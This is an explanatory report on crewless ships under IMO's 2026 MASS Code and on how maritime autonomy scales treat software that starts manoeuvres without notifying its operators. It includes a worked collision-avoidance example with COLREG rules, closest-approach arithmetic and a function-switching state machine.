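# Crewless ships that start autonomous functions without notifying their operators

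## Crewless ships and the systems that run them

A crewless ship sails with nobody aboard. People in a control room ashore may steer it over a radio or satellite link, software on the ship may steer it, or a ship may use both. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes the safety rules for shipping, uses a wider term, maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), for a ship that can operate, to varying degrees, without human interaction, whether or not it carries a crew. On some of these ships, the software can begin a manoeuvre on its own without notifying anyone.

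In an invented but ordinary case, a cargo ship with nobody aboard is heading north along a coast when its radar detects another vessel approaching from the right, on a course that will bring the two too close. Under the collision regulations (COLREG, a 1972 convention that sets the traffic rules at sea), a powered ship must keep clear of another crossing from its starboard (right) side. The software turns the ship to starboard, steers it behind the other vessel and returns it to the planned track some minutes later. The operator, who is looking after four ships from a control room ashore, receives no alarm or message.

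A crewless ship that manoeuvres without notifying its operator may be working as its designers intended. Under the main international rulebook for such ships, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, action to avoid a collision should be timely, rest on an assessment of the risk, keep within safe operating limits and not create some other intolerable danger. The collision-avoidance provision contains no duty to notify anybody. A separate provision on following the route states that the navigation system should alert the master when circumstances make a departure from the voyage plan necessary. But it also allows the ship to stray from the planned line within preset limits, so a modest turn probably sets off no alert. The operator could look the manoeuvre up afterwards, since the ship should log its automated decisions in enough detail for someone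 to reconstruct them, but by then it would be too late to object.

Limiting notifications to operators saves money. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes SEAMLESS, a project that tried out fleet management from shore in the Oslofjord in May 2026. In normal operation, the shore crew sees only the most critical information about each ship, so it can watch several at once. When a ship runs into a challenge, the crew gets an alert and the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships have trouble together, another shore crew takes over responsibility. Håvard Nordahl of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF Ocean says the aim is to make ships "more independent so that one crew can oversee multiple vessels". An operator who had to read a message about every small turn could not watch many ships, and most of the saving would be lost. The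 system therefore depends heavily on what counts as a challenge and on whether the equipment aboard recognises one.

### Crewless, remotely operated, autonomous

A ship can be crewless, remotely operated or autonomous without being the other two, though people often use the words interchangeably. "Crewless" means that no crew is aboard. "Remotely operated" means that someone outside the ship is running its functions. "Autonomous", as IMO defines it, describes processes or equipment designed and verified to determine control actions without human intervention, under specified conditions.

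Reach Remote 1 is a crewless 24-metre Norwegian vessel that maps and inspects the seabed. Going by its makers' descriptions, it is mostly remotely operated. When Kongsberg Maritime, which developed the technology, delivered the vessel, the plan was for people in a centre at Horten, Norway, to control it, with more autonomous functions added gradually. In October 2025 the Norwegian authorities permitted it to work entirely by remote operation with no support vessel nearby, according to *Reach Remote 1* (2025), a notice to investors from its owner, Reach Subsea. Kongsberg Maritime says the authority wanted extensive reporting and risk assessments first. The vessel has since worked in British waters, under an arrangement described in the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026).

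Marit's builders designed the all-electric ship to cross the Oslofjord with no crew, but in mid-2026 she still had two people aboard while waiting for final approval, as Krogness reports. They can take control if necessary, which suggests that they don't normally have it.

The Hokuren Maru No. 2 is a 173-metre Japanese ship that carries lorries of raw milk from Hokkaido to a port north of Tokyo. Engineers fitted it with sensors and navigation software years after it was built. The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (2026) reports that the ship passed its last statutory inspection on 9 February 2026 and may now navigate autonomously in commercial service. The certificate covers how the ship navigates, not whether anyone is aboard.

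Autonomy belongs to individual functions, and the MASS Code treats it that way. IMO wants the Code's provisions applied to each autonomous or remote function "even where persons are on board to handle other functions". Navigation has four sub-functions: planning the voyage, keeping track of the surroundings, avoiding collisions and groundings, and carrying out and monitoring the route. Any of them may be autonomous or remotely operated while the rest are not. Sub-functions can be divided further, because a "control action" in the Code may be gathering information, analysing it, making the decision or carrying it out, and a person could do one of these while software does another.

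The engine room can also be run differently from the rest of the ship. Krogness mentions three ships that sail without a chief engineer aboard; one engineer in a centre ashore oversees all three. The navigator is meant to move ashore next, then the captain. Arrangements may also change during a voyage, with software steering in open water and a person steering into port.

MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* describes autonomy in the usual way, as a range from automation with a crew aboard to vessels that make decisions independently. Formal scales divide that range into levels based on how the operator and the ship's software share decisions. The range is a handy description, but whether a ship is autonomous depends on the function and the leg of the voyage.

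### The four parts of the system

The onboard autonomous navigation system (ANS) can navigate the ship without human intervention under specified conditions. It should monitor everything that affects safe navigation, predict how the situation will develop, and change course or speed when necessary. It works from a voyage plan, which IMO says it should not be able to use or modify until the master has approved the plan and checked that it is correct. The ANS does not need this approval to steer around another ship. If the ANS fails, there should be another way to operate the ship safely.

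A remote operations centre (ROC) is a place away from the ship from which people, called remote operators, can operate some or all of its functions. Remote operators need to be at least as qualified as the existing convention on seafarers' training requires. According to the Nippon.com article *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*, Japan's autonomous ships have two such centres, a fixed one in Nishinomiya and one in a trailer that can do the same job from various points on the coast. Only one location may control a ship at a time, and displays both in the centre and aboard should show which one. Operators should also be able to see which systems they can control, how good the connection is, and whether the ship has gone outside the conditions it can safely handle.

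A communication link connects the ship to the centre. The Code sets no figure for bandwidth or delay, but the link has to be adequate for the particular ship and waters, keep its full capacity after any single failure, and carry data in a preset order of priority when capacity drops. On a poor connection, a message about what the software is doing may therefore have to wait behind data with a higher priority. If the link fails altogether, even a ship that normally reports every manoeuvre can't do so. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* summarises the debate before adoption, in which one view was that the Code did not yet deal sufficiently with connectivity and the governance of networks.

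The master is the person in command. Every MASS must have exactly one master at any given time, no matter how much of the work software does, and the master remains responsible for the ship's safe operation. If nobody is aboard, the master may work from the ROC. In the invented case above, the master could be in the same room as the operator and not know that the ship had just changed course.

### Envelope, domain and fallback

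In the rules, the operational envelope (OE) describes what the whole ship can and cannot do safely: where it may sail, in what weather and traffic, with what radio coverage, and how people and software divide the tasks. An operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions in which one system or function works as intended. The envelope includes the domains of all the relevant systems. A fallback state is a predefined state that the ship enters when it can no longer stay within its envelope.

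Suppose that a ship's collision-avoidance system depends partly on cameras, and thick fog comes down. The system is now outside its ODD, but the ship may still be inside its OE if the envelope allows for a remote operator to take over the steering by radar. IMO calls this a degraded state, and the voyage can go on. If the link to the operator then drops while fog still blocks the cameras, the ship has left its envelope. It should go into one of its fallback states, which might mean stopping and holding position, or dropping anchor in shallow water. The designers have to choose and test these states beforehand, and entering one should not create an intolerable risk. If the fallback fails, contingency plans come into effect.

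Overriding a function means taking control of it while it is running autonomously or remotely. This report also uses two terms that the Code does not define. Invocation is the moment when the on-board system starts an autonomous function or switches to another one. Notification is a message telling a person or unit outside the ship that a function will start, has started or has ended. The northbound cargo ship's system invoked a function, but no notification was sent.

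### What the MASS Code is

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its 111th session, held in London from 13 to 22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The Code is non-mandatory, and IMO (2026) explains that governments can try it out while the organisation prepares a binding version. In keeping with that status, nearly every provision uses "should". A ship that follows the Code must still comply with the collision regulations and the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on how owners build, equip and run merchant ships. The Code supplements these older treaties where their drafters assumed there would be people aboard.

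The Code covers only cargo ships to which chapter I of SOLAS applies and their remote operations centres. It applies only where the flag state (the country that registers the ship) finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) puts the lower limit at 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, but IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller MASS as far as practicable. The Code excludes passenger ships, warships, naval auxiliaries, other government ships on non-commercial service, and high-speed cargo craft.

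The ships now at work appear to fall outside these limits. Reach Remote 1, at 24 metres, is almost certainly below the tonnage limit. SOLAS chapter I covers international voyages, but Marit crosses a Norwegian fjord and the Hokuren Maru No. 2 runs between Japanese ports. One of the four ships in Japan's programme is a passenger ferry. All of these ships depend on the decisions of national authorities, and lessons from them reach the Code only indirectly. The Code's drafters chiefly had in mind large ships trading between countries, and hardly any crewless ships of that kind exist yet. Reiner (2026), in *Autonomy Offshore*, calls the crewless ocean-going cargo ship "a longer-term regulatory and technical challenge" and finds the nearer market in small craft that survey seabeds and inspect pipelines.

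The Code is also goal-based, most of all in its third part, which covers navigation, connectivity and remote operation. For each subject it sets a goal, the functions a ship needs to reach it, and often the performance expected. It does not fix the distance at which a ship must begin to turn. Much of the detail goes into each ship's concept of operations, a document describing the ship and how people and systems will run it. The flag state assesses this document. Two ships could therefore both comply with the Code but differ considerably in how much they report to shore.

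IMO plans to develop a binding version of the Code from 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 through a new SOLAS chapter. Before that, governments will submit data on how the voluntary Code works in practice, in what is called an experience-building phase. Several delegations thought the dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious. It kept 2030 as the target for adoption but, according to IMO, acknowledged that it might have to revisit the date.

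The experience-building phase does not yet have a framework because the working group ran out of time in May. The job passed to the committee's next session, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), the letter of invitation, schedules for 14 to 18 December 2026. As of early December, nobody has settled which data governments will report. The session's draft tasks include a reporting template and a specification for the supporting database. The committee also agreed in May that the experience-building phase would be a better time to consider Saudi Arabia's proposal to write human-automation interaction into the Code, so the voluntary Code does not include it.

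## What autonomy scales say about informing the operator

Engineers and regulators have produced many scales of machine autonomy. On most of them, a higher number means that software makes more of the decisions. A few also specify what the operator hears about those decisions. One of these, which appears in a British code of practice and a guide for European navies, runs from 0 to 5: manned, operated, directed, delegated, monitored and autonomous. At level 5, the operator hears nothing about the software's decisions.

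### Where the silent level came from

In 2011 the European Defence Agency, an EU body that supports military cooperation, began SARUMS, a project on the safe use of unmanned vessels. The project's working group finished the first edition of its guide in May 2018, and the agency released the first public edition, *Best Practice Guide for Unmanned Maritime Systems Handling, Operations, Design and Regulations*, in 2022.

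Maritime UK's *Being a Responsible Industry* (2017), the first version of the British code, came out six months before the guide's first edition, but the code's levels did not originate in Britain. Maritime UK, an industry body, named the SARUMS group as the notable developer of such scales and described its own code as aligned with the group's guide, which must already have been circulating in some form. The guide bases its diagram of the levels on an earlier document, so SARUMS may not have invented them either.

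The British code did not include the wording about notification until 2018. The 2017 version describes levels 4 and 5 in identical words, so even a fully autonomous vessel "reports its action". This was apparently a misprint, since there would be no point in having two identical levels. Maritime UK's *MASS UK Code of Practice Version 2* (2018) has a new description of level 5. The vessel has the greatest possible independence "within the context of the system capabilities and limitations", and its on-board systems start autonomous functions "at occasions decided by the same, without notifying any external units or operators". The European guide has almost the same sentence, with "Controllers" in place of "operators". The Society of Maritime Industries' *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice Version 8* still has the wording.

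The document is now in its ninth version and is called the Guide to Best Practice. It has no legal status, but some manufacturers' clients require compliance with it when they negotiate contracts, according to *Maritime Autonomous Systems Regulatory Working Group (MASRWG)*, the Society of Maritime Industries' page about the group that writes it.

The scale's naval origin probably helps explain why it has a silent level. The SARUMS guide covers underwater vehicles as well as surface ones, and radio hardly works under water, so a submerged vehicle that had to report every turn could do very little.

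### One turn at six levels

The European guide illustrates its levels with one manoeuvre, a turn to a new course. The northbound cargo ship from the earlier example can make that turn at each level.

At level 0, **manned**, a crew aboard decides to turn and carries out the turn.

At level 1, **operated**, the operator ashore decides and sends a command, such as a turn, and the ship carries it out without replying. The ship may supply sensor data, but it cannot reason, so it makes no proposals for anyone to veto.

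At level 2, **directed**, the software can assess the situation and propose the turn, but the operator decides. If the operator refuses or doesn't answer, the ship stays on its old course. The guide also calls this management by consent.

At level 3, **delegated**, the software decides to turn the ship and tells the operator before doing so. The operator may veto the turn within a set time, which the guide doesn't specify. If no veto arrives in time, the ship turns, whether the operator agreed, was busy with another ship or had left the room.

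At level 4, **monitored**, the software decides, turns the ship and then reports the turn to the operator. It doesn't wait for a response, so the operator can't veto the turn and can at most take control afterwards.

At level 5, **autonomous**, the software decides, turns the ship and sends nothing.

At level 4 (monitored), the software can therefore already turn the ship without the operator's approval, but it reports the turn to the operator. At level 5 (autonomous), it no longer does. The European guide gives this as the main difference between the two levels.

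It is unclear how much information the operator loses at level 5. A level 4 vessel reports its general state as well as its actions, and the description of level 5 mentions neither. But it explicitly rules out only notification that a function is starting. A level 5 ship could still transmit its position and heading every few seconds, and an operator who happened to be looking at the chart would see it turn. The phrase "external units" is broad. Read literally, it includes the ship that the northbound vessel is avoiding, yet the collision regulations require a powered ship to signal such a turn with its whistle when the two are in sight of each other. The drafters presumably meant control stations.

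Both documents mark a boundary on the scale called the authority divisor. In the European guide it lies between directed and delegated, where control passes from the person to the system. Neither document names the boundary between monitored and autonomous, where the system stops reporting to the operator. The drafters evidently thought that losing the right to be asked was the big change, and that losing the report was a further step in the same direction. That is reasonable if the scale is about authority. But without the report, an operator looking after several ships may not know there is anything to object to.

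A ship can also reach the silent level by accident. The European guide distinguishes deliberate autonomy, in which the vessel is silent as planned and equipped to manage alone, from emergent autonomy, in which something unforeseen has cut off communication. In the emergent case, the vessel may not be designed or equipped for autonomous control, and it may behave unpredictably. The operator hears nothing in either case, so labelling the ship's current condition "level 5" would not show whether anyone had intended it.

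Maritime UK's 2018 version suggests that level 5 might not be appropriate in heavy traffic for a ship with a polluting or dangerous cargo.

### Other scales

The best-known older scale also came from work on undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listed ten ways for a person and a computer to share a job. At the lowest levels the person does the work or picks from options the computer supplies. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it tells the person what it is going to do in plenty of time for them to stop it.

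From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out. At level 7 the computer always reports what it did. At level 8 it reports only if the person asks, and at level 9 only if it determines that the person should know. At level 10 the computer also determines whether to do the job at all.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale thus has several levels where the SARUMS scale jumps straight from a report to no report. These extra levels are useful for ships. A ship that turns silently but keeps a log for the operator to consult is close to their level 8. The SEAMLESS arrangement in the Oslofjord, which alerts the shore crew when a ship runs into a challenge, is closer to level 9, except that the designers presumably set the alert threshold in advance. On the British scale, the routine turns of both ships would be level 5.

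Bureau Veritas, a French classification society (a company that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them), has a scale similar to the SARUMS one. Its *Guidelines for Autonomous Shipping* defines five degrees of automation, A0 to A4. At A3 the system acts without waiting for confirmation but always informs a person. At A4 it informs a person only in an emergency. The British wording has no exception for emergencies, so on a literal reading a level 5 ship could begin an emergency stop without sending a message about it.

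The *LR Code for Unmanned Marine Systems* (2017), from another classification society, Lloyd's Register, has seven autonomy levels, AL 0 to AL 6. At AL 4 the system acts under human supervision, and people get an opportunity to override its high-impact decisions. AL 5 and AL 6 are both "fully autonomous", but people rarely supervise an AL 5 system, and nobody supervises an AL 6 system during its mission. Neither definition mentions informing anyone, so an AL 6 ship could send a message after every turn without losing its rating.

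IMO's earlier scheme has four degrees of autonomy and does not cover reporting. Degree one is a ship with some automated processes, some of which may run unsupervised because seafarers aboard are ready to take over. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* describes degrees two and three as remotely controlled ships, with and without seafarers aboard respectively, and degree four as a ship whose operating system can make decisions by itself. None of these three degrees mentions unsupervised operation. IMO devised the degrees to review how its existing treaties would apply to autonomous ships. West P&I's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a note from a marine insurer, points out that the degrees are not mandatory and that IMO did not intend them for classifying conventional ships now in service.

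The table covers the levels at which software carries out the action, and sorts them by whether a person gets a message about it.

| Scale | Before the action | Always, after the action | Only in some cases | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Defence Agency and Maritime UK | 2 (waits for approval), 3 (allows time for a veto) | 4 | None | 5 |
| Sheridan and Verplank | 5 (waits for approval), 6 (allows time to stop it) | 7 | 8 (on request), 9 and 10 (if the computer so determines) | None |
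| Bureau Veritas | A2 | A3 | A4 (emergencies) | None |
| Lloyd's Register | Implied at AL 4 for high-impact decisions | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| IMO, degree four | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Someone who hears only that a ship is "fully autonomous" can't tell whether its operator will get a message after every manoeuvre, in emergencies or not at all.

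### Permission, information and supervision

The scales differ partly because they don't separate three facts about a function: whether the software needs permission to start it, whether anyone gets a message about it, and whether anyone is supervising. A designer can change any one of these without changing the others.

Suppose the northbound ship turns without sending a message while its operator is watching a live radar picture. She sees the heading change and could step in. The ship has notified nobody, so the turn belongs at level 5 on the British scale. But a human was supervising, so it would be about AL 4 on the Lloyd's Register scale.

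If the ship reports every turn to a control room where nobody is on duty at night, it is at level 4 on the British scale because it sends the reports, and at AL 6 on the Lloyd's Register scale because nobody is supervising. The two scales rank the ships in opposite orders, but neither is wrong, because the British ranking depends on reporting at this point and the Lloyd's Register ranking depends on supervision.

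The name "monitored" adds to the confusion, because in both the British and the European text the person at that level "may monitor" events. The definition includes a report but does not require anyone to read it.

Permission isn't clear-cut either, because a person can give it in advance. A master who approves a voyage plan agrees to every turn in it, possibly days beforehand, and need not be notified when the ship makes each one. The European guide describes a version of this called deterministic control, in which the plan stays fixed throughout the mission and the controller can predict the vessel's behaviour in detail by running a simulation in parallel. An operator who gets no messages can therefore still work out what the ship should be doing. The guide contrasts this with a dynamic plan, which the software may change during the mission and whose results nobody can predict in detail.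 Collision avoidance is closer to the dynamic case, because the master can approve the rules for avoiding other ships but doesn't know which ships will turn up.

The European Defence Agency expects every vessel, including autonomous ones, to have at least one person as its controller, though that person may only be on standby. An "unsupervised" ship in this sense should still have a controller, but nobody is watching it at the moment.

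The Royal Navy has proposed a scale that separates some of these things. Version 6 of the British code included updated guidance on it, according to Maritime UK, and Version 8 sets it out in full. Each system gets a number from 1 to 4 for its automation and a letter from A to D for human oversight. A means that operators aboard are in control, B that an operator elsewhere controls the vessel continuously, C that supervision from elsewhere may be intermittent, and D that there is no supervision. A vessel that can plan and act for itself is 4C if an operator checks on it now and then, and 4D if nobody does. Under condition C, one operator may supervise several vessels, which is close to what the companies running small fleets from shore intend.

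This is an improvement, because a change in staffing no longer looks like a change in the software. But the scheme has no symbol for notification. Two vessels could both be rated 4C even if only one reports its turns, and the other's operator would notice a turn only by looking at the right moment.

### One number for a whole ship

A more general criticism is that no single level, however well defined, can describe a ship. The documents that contain the scales mostly acknowledge this. In an example from the British code, a vessel navigates at level 4 while deploying a payload, such as survey equipment, at level 2. The same vessel might navigate at level 4 in the open ocean but at level 1 where a vessel traffic service, the marine counterpart of air traffic control, is managing shipping. Lloyd's Register likewise allows a complex system to combine parts at different levels, and a highly autonomous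 system to fall back on a less autonomous one. According to the SARUMS working group, most unmanned systems are designed to mix control methods.

One Sea, an industry alliance, objected to scales that mix automation with the number of people aboard. gCaptain's *Defining the levels of automation* reports One Sea's proposal to rank ships by how much human attention they need. Päivi Haikkola of One Sea argued that remote control is separate from automation, since people can operate ships remotely at various levels of automation. The objection clearly applies to IMO's four degrees, because moving from degree two to degree three means taking the seafarers off a remotely controlled ship, which need not involve any change to its software.

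According to a glossary from EMSA, the European Union's maritime safety agency, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) grades a process on two scales, from C0 to C2 for human control and from A0 to A2 for degree of automation. A pair of grades can show that a process is both highly automated and under close human control, which a single number tends to hide. Neither scale covers whether the system sends the operator a message.

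IMO eventually stopped trying to grade each ship's autonomy. IACS's *MASS Position paper* (2023) records that IMO's safety committee agreed in June 2023 to use "modes of operation" as a working term for the future MASS Code. IACS is the international association of classification societies, whose members have to check these systems and need to know what the terms mean. The terms were still inconsistent in February 2024, when IACS's *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024), submitted to IMO, tried to consolidate and standardise them.

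In the Code that IMO adopted in 2026, a mode of operation is the condition under which a ship's functions run: autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people aboard. The mode may change between phases of a voyage, and the concept of operations should set out the procedures and criteria for changing it. For each mode, the description should identify:

- which functions are autonomous or remotely operated;
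- how those functions are allocated to different agents;
- how the functions are supervised, and by which agents;
- where the agents are, aboard or elsewhere;
- which other systems and personnel take part.

For the northbound ship, the description might assign collision avoidance to the autonomous navigation system in open water, supervised by a remote operator ashore, and to the remote operator near the port. This is longer than "level 4" but much more useful to an inspector. The record that accompanies the ship's safety certificate should also include a summary of the task allocation.

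An "agent" in the Code can be a person or software, so an entry showing that a function has a supervisor doesn't by itself show that a person is watching. The Code does separately call for human oversight of the ship's operations. The list also has no item for notification, so an owner could complete every entry for collision avoidance without recording whether the operator gets a message before a turn, after it or never. The flag state can still ask about this, because the concept of operations should also cover monitoring and intervention from the ship and the remote operations centre.

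The Code calls a function "autonomous" if it runs without human intervention, whether or not it notifies the operator. A ship that reports every turn can therefore have autonomous collision avoidance under the Code, but on the British scale the reports would put it at level 4, one step below "autonomous".

The Code covers notification event by event. Under the chapter that defines the modes, a ship that can no longer stay within its operational envelope should be able to notify its remote operators, and its crew if it has one, both when it is entering a fallback state and while it is operating in one.

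## How the on-board system decides to start a function

A routine avoidance turn doesn't put a ship into a fallback state, so the Code's provision on notifying operators of fallback doesn't apply to it. The software decides whether to turn by repeating a cycle, several times a second in some designs. It reads the sensors, combines their data into a picture of the nearby ships, predicts how those ships will move and checks whether any will come too close. Most cycles lead to no change, but if a ship will come too close, the software chooses a response, carries it out and checks the result in later cycles.

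In this example, the cargo ship from the earlier sections is heading due north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour). The other vessel is 4 nautical miles east and 5 north of it, heading due west at 12 knots.

### From sensors to tracks

IMO expects the navigation system to monitor and predict continuously, taking account of its own capability and the current mode of operation. The provision does not specify any sensors, but many designs use radar, cameras and the automatic identification system (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio.

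Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *NavEYE* that no single source of data on nearby vessels is good enough alone. AIS reports arrive infrequently, sometimes drop out, and don't cover vessels that aren't transmitting. Radar detects vessels whether or not they transmit, but waves and bad weather interfere with it, and it becomes less accurate with distance. A camera can show what type of vessel is nearby, but it doesn't directly measure the vessel's position or speed. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light and is common on self-driving cars, usually reaches only 100 to 200 metres, while a ship that the system needs to detect may be several miles away.

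Each sensor produces its own list of objects, so the software has to work out which entries refer to the same ship. Liu and colleagues' system compares every AIS entry with every radar entry on latitude, longitude, speed and course. It divides each difference by the typical error for that quantity, so a 3-degree difference in course counts for little if course estimates are often off by 5 degrees. It then squares the four results, adds them and takes the square root to get the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how much the two entries differ. The system discards pairs whose distance is above a set limit and, from the rest, picks the one-to-one matching with the smallest total distance.

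Next, the system merges each matched pair into a track, a running estimate of one ship's position, speed and course. AIS position error stays fairly steady because it comes mainly from satellite positioning, but radar error grows with distance. Fixed weights would count radar too little at close range and too much far away, so Liu and colleagues vary the weights with distance.

Under the Code, the system should also provide a means at this stage of making its information and analysis accessible "as necessary". An operator should be able to call up the tracks, but the provision doesn't require the ship to send them to anybody.

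### Predicting the closest approach

With a track for the other vessel, the software can calculate when the two ships will be closest and how far apart they will then be. Let r be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and v its velocity relative to one's own. If both ships keep their course and speed, the time and distance at the closest point of approach are:

t = −(r · v) / (v · v)

d = |r + vt|

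The dot means multiplying the two east-west components, multiplying the two north-south components, and adding the two products. The vertical bars mean the length of what is inside them.

For the northbound ship, with east and north as the positive directions, r is (4, 5). The other vessel's velocity is (−12, 0) and the ship's own is (0, 12), so v is (−12, −12). Then:

- r · v = 4 × (−12) + 5 × (−12) = −108
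- v · v = 144 + 144 = 288
- t = 108 / 288 = 0.375 hours, or 22.5 minutes
- r + vt = (4 − 4.5, 5 − 4.5) = (−0.5, 0.5), so d is about 0.71 nautical miles

Suppose that the designers have set a limit of 1 mile. The predicted distance breaches it, and the software starts an avoidance turn.

The ships wouldn't have collided. The other vessel would have crossed a mile ahead of the northbound ship after 20 minutes, and five minutes later the northbound ship would have crossed a mile behind it. The software turns the ship because the closest approach, 0.71 miles, is less than the 1-mile limit that somebody chose. With a half-mile limit, the ship would have kept its course.

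Systems usually apply a time limit as well, since a close pass two hours away isn't urgent. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple system that treats another ship as a threat only if the gap is closing now and the closest approach will come within a set look-ahead time and be nearer than a set distance. The northbound ship turns at once with a look-ahead time of 30 minutes and waits seven and a half minutes with one of 15, but the Code specifies neither figure.

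When several ships qualify as threats, the same system gives each a risk score. The score is higher when the closest approach is sooner, the predicted distance is smaller or the ships are closing faster. Other methods replace the circular limit with a ship domain, an area around the vessel that others should stay out of. The review *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) describes domains whose boundaries come from probability distributions fitted to data, and risk models that include the weather.

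All this depends on a forecast, and the formulas above hold only while both ships go straight. Some designs use a more cautious forecast at close range. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) assumes constant velocities in ordinary encounters but in emergencies switches to set-based prediction, which covers everywhere a vessel could soon reach.

### What the collision rules leave open

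IMO expects the navigation system to have a means of acting in accordance with COLREG to prevent collisions, groundings and allisions (striking a fixed object such as a pier). A handful of the rules do most of the work, and *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019), which presents a design for autonomous surface vehicles, summarises them:

- **Rule 8:** a change of course or speed should be large enough for other vessels to notice, not a string of small adjustments.
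- **Rule 13:** an overtaking vessel keeps clear, on whichever side it likes.
- **Rule 14:** two powered vessels meeting head-on both turn to starboard.
- **Rule 15:** when two powered vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way, preferably by passing behind.
- **Rule 16:** the vessel that has to give way acts early and decisively.
- **Rule 17:** the other vessel stands on, meaning that it keeps its course and speed. It may act if the first vessel plainly isn't giving way, and it should act once the first vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone.

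The other vessel is about 39 degrees to the right of the northbound ship's bow, so Rule 15 requires the northbound ship to give way. It cannot speed up to cross in front, but it can slow down or turn to starboard, and either way the other vessel passes ahead.

Rule 8 then affects the size of the turn. If the ship turned at once and the turn took no time, a change of only 6 degrees would raise the predicted distance from 0.71 miles to 1.04. That satisfies the 1-mile limit, but people on the other vessel might not notice the turn. A 30-degree turn is much easier to see and raises the distance to about 2.3 miles. The 2019 design penalises course and speed changes in a way that favours one clear manoeuvre over several slight ones.

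Rule 17 sometimes requires a ship to hold its course. If the other vessel had come from the left, the northbound ship should at first have held its course, even with a predicted distance of 0.71 miles. A program that avoided every vessel would break the rule, and might turn the ship just as the other vessel turned to avoid it.

COLREG leaves many of the numbers out. Rule 14 doesn't define how nearly opposite two courses must be for a meeting to count as head-on, so developers set the limit according to their own reading of the rule. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, note that earlier studies used 5 or 15 degrees either side of exactly opposite, and choose 5. The 2019 design uses 22.5 degrees to make the classification more robust, although the court decisions it cites suggest 6. The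 limit can change what a ship does when another vessel approaches slightly to the left, 10 degrees off the opposite course. With a 15-degree limit, the software treats the meeting as head-on and turns to starboard. With a 5-degree limit, it treats the meeting as a crossing and holds course because the other vessel has to give way.

"Good seamanship" is even harder to program. Rule 8 requires due regard for it when a ship acts to avoid a collision, and Rule 2 refers to the precautions required by the ordinary practice of seamen. A programmer can't reduce it to a number, as they can, debatably, with "nearly opposite". It includes guessing that a fishing boat is about to haul in its nets, or slowing down near a ferry berth because a vessel usually comes out of it. A programmer could write rules for both, but the phrase mainly covers situations that nobody listed. Rule 2 also allows a ship to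 depart from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger, so software that never departed from them wouldn't fully comply.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) points out that even the plainer terms "safe distance" and "shall give way" have no standard quantitative definitions, which makes them difficult to turn into algorithms and makes compliance difficult to verify. It describes fuzzy logic, which works with degrees instead of sharp limits, as one response. The software takes the distance, the relative speed and the ship's ability to manoeuvre, and produces a grade such as "slightly adjust" or "strongly avoid". These grades are closer to how a mariner talks, but somebody still has to decide where "strongly" begins.

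A newer idea is to use models trained on images and text. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes one that responds to an unusual situation by either proposing a single cautious manoeuvre, with a short reason, or abstaining. It is meant for the interval between an alert and a human taking over, not to replace the ordinary collision-avoidance software.

The Code refers to COLREG but adds no numbers where COLREG is vague, so a flag state that approves a ship's design also accepts the angles and distances in that design.

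### The layer that switches functions

A supervisory layer selects which function runs. Designers often build it as a state machine, a program that is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states and moves between them when written conditions are met. The table gives an invented example for the northbound ship. If the conditions for two functions hold at once, the one with the higher priority runs.

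| Priority | Function | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency manoeuvre | Another ship will come within 0.3 miles in under 4 minutes | The other ship is moving away |
| 2 | Avoidance turn | d is below 1 mile and t is between 0 and 30 minutes | d would be above 1.3 miles on the original heading, or the other ship has passed |
| 3 | Route following | Neither of the others is running | One of the others starts |

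Every move from one row to another is an invocation. In practice, the start conditions would include more than traffic. The IMO wants the design documents for each autonomous function to state the capabilities and limitations that apply before activation. The software should also check that conditions are still within the function's limits.

The avoidance turn starts at 1 mile but doesn't end until the distance exceeds 1.3 miles. This gap, which engineers call hysteresis, keeps the ship from repeatedly starting and stopping the turn, as it could with a single limit if the prediction hovered around it. *A COLREGs-Compliant Motion Planner for Autonomous Maneuvering of Marine Vessels* (Bergman, Ljungqvist and colleagues, 2020) also uses separate thresholds, for both time and distance.

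The software also has to test the predicted distance on the original heading. Once the ship has turned 30 degrees, the predicted distance on its new heading is 2.3 miles. If the software tested that figure, it would turn the ship north again, the predicted distance would fall below 1 mile, and the software would start another avoidance turn. In this case the ship could resume its northerly heading after about seven minutes and still pass 1.3 miles clear, on a line about two-thirds of a mile east of the original one.

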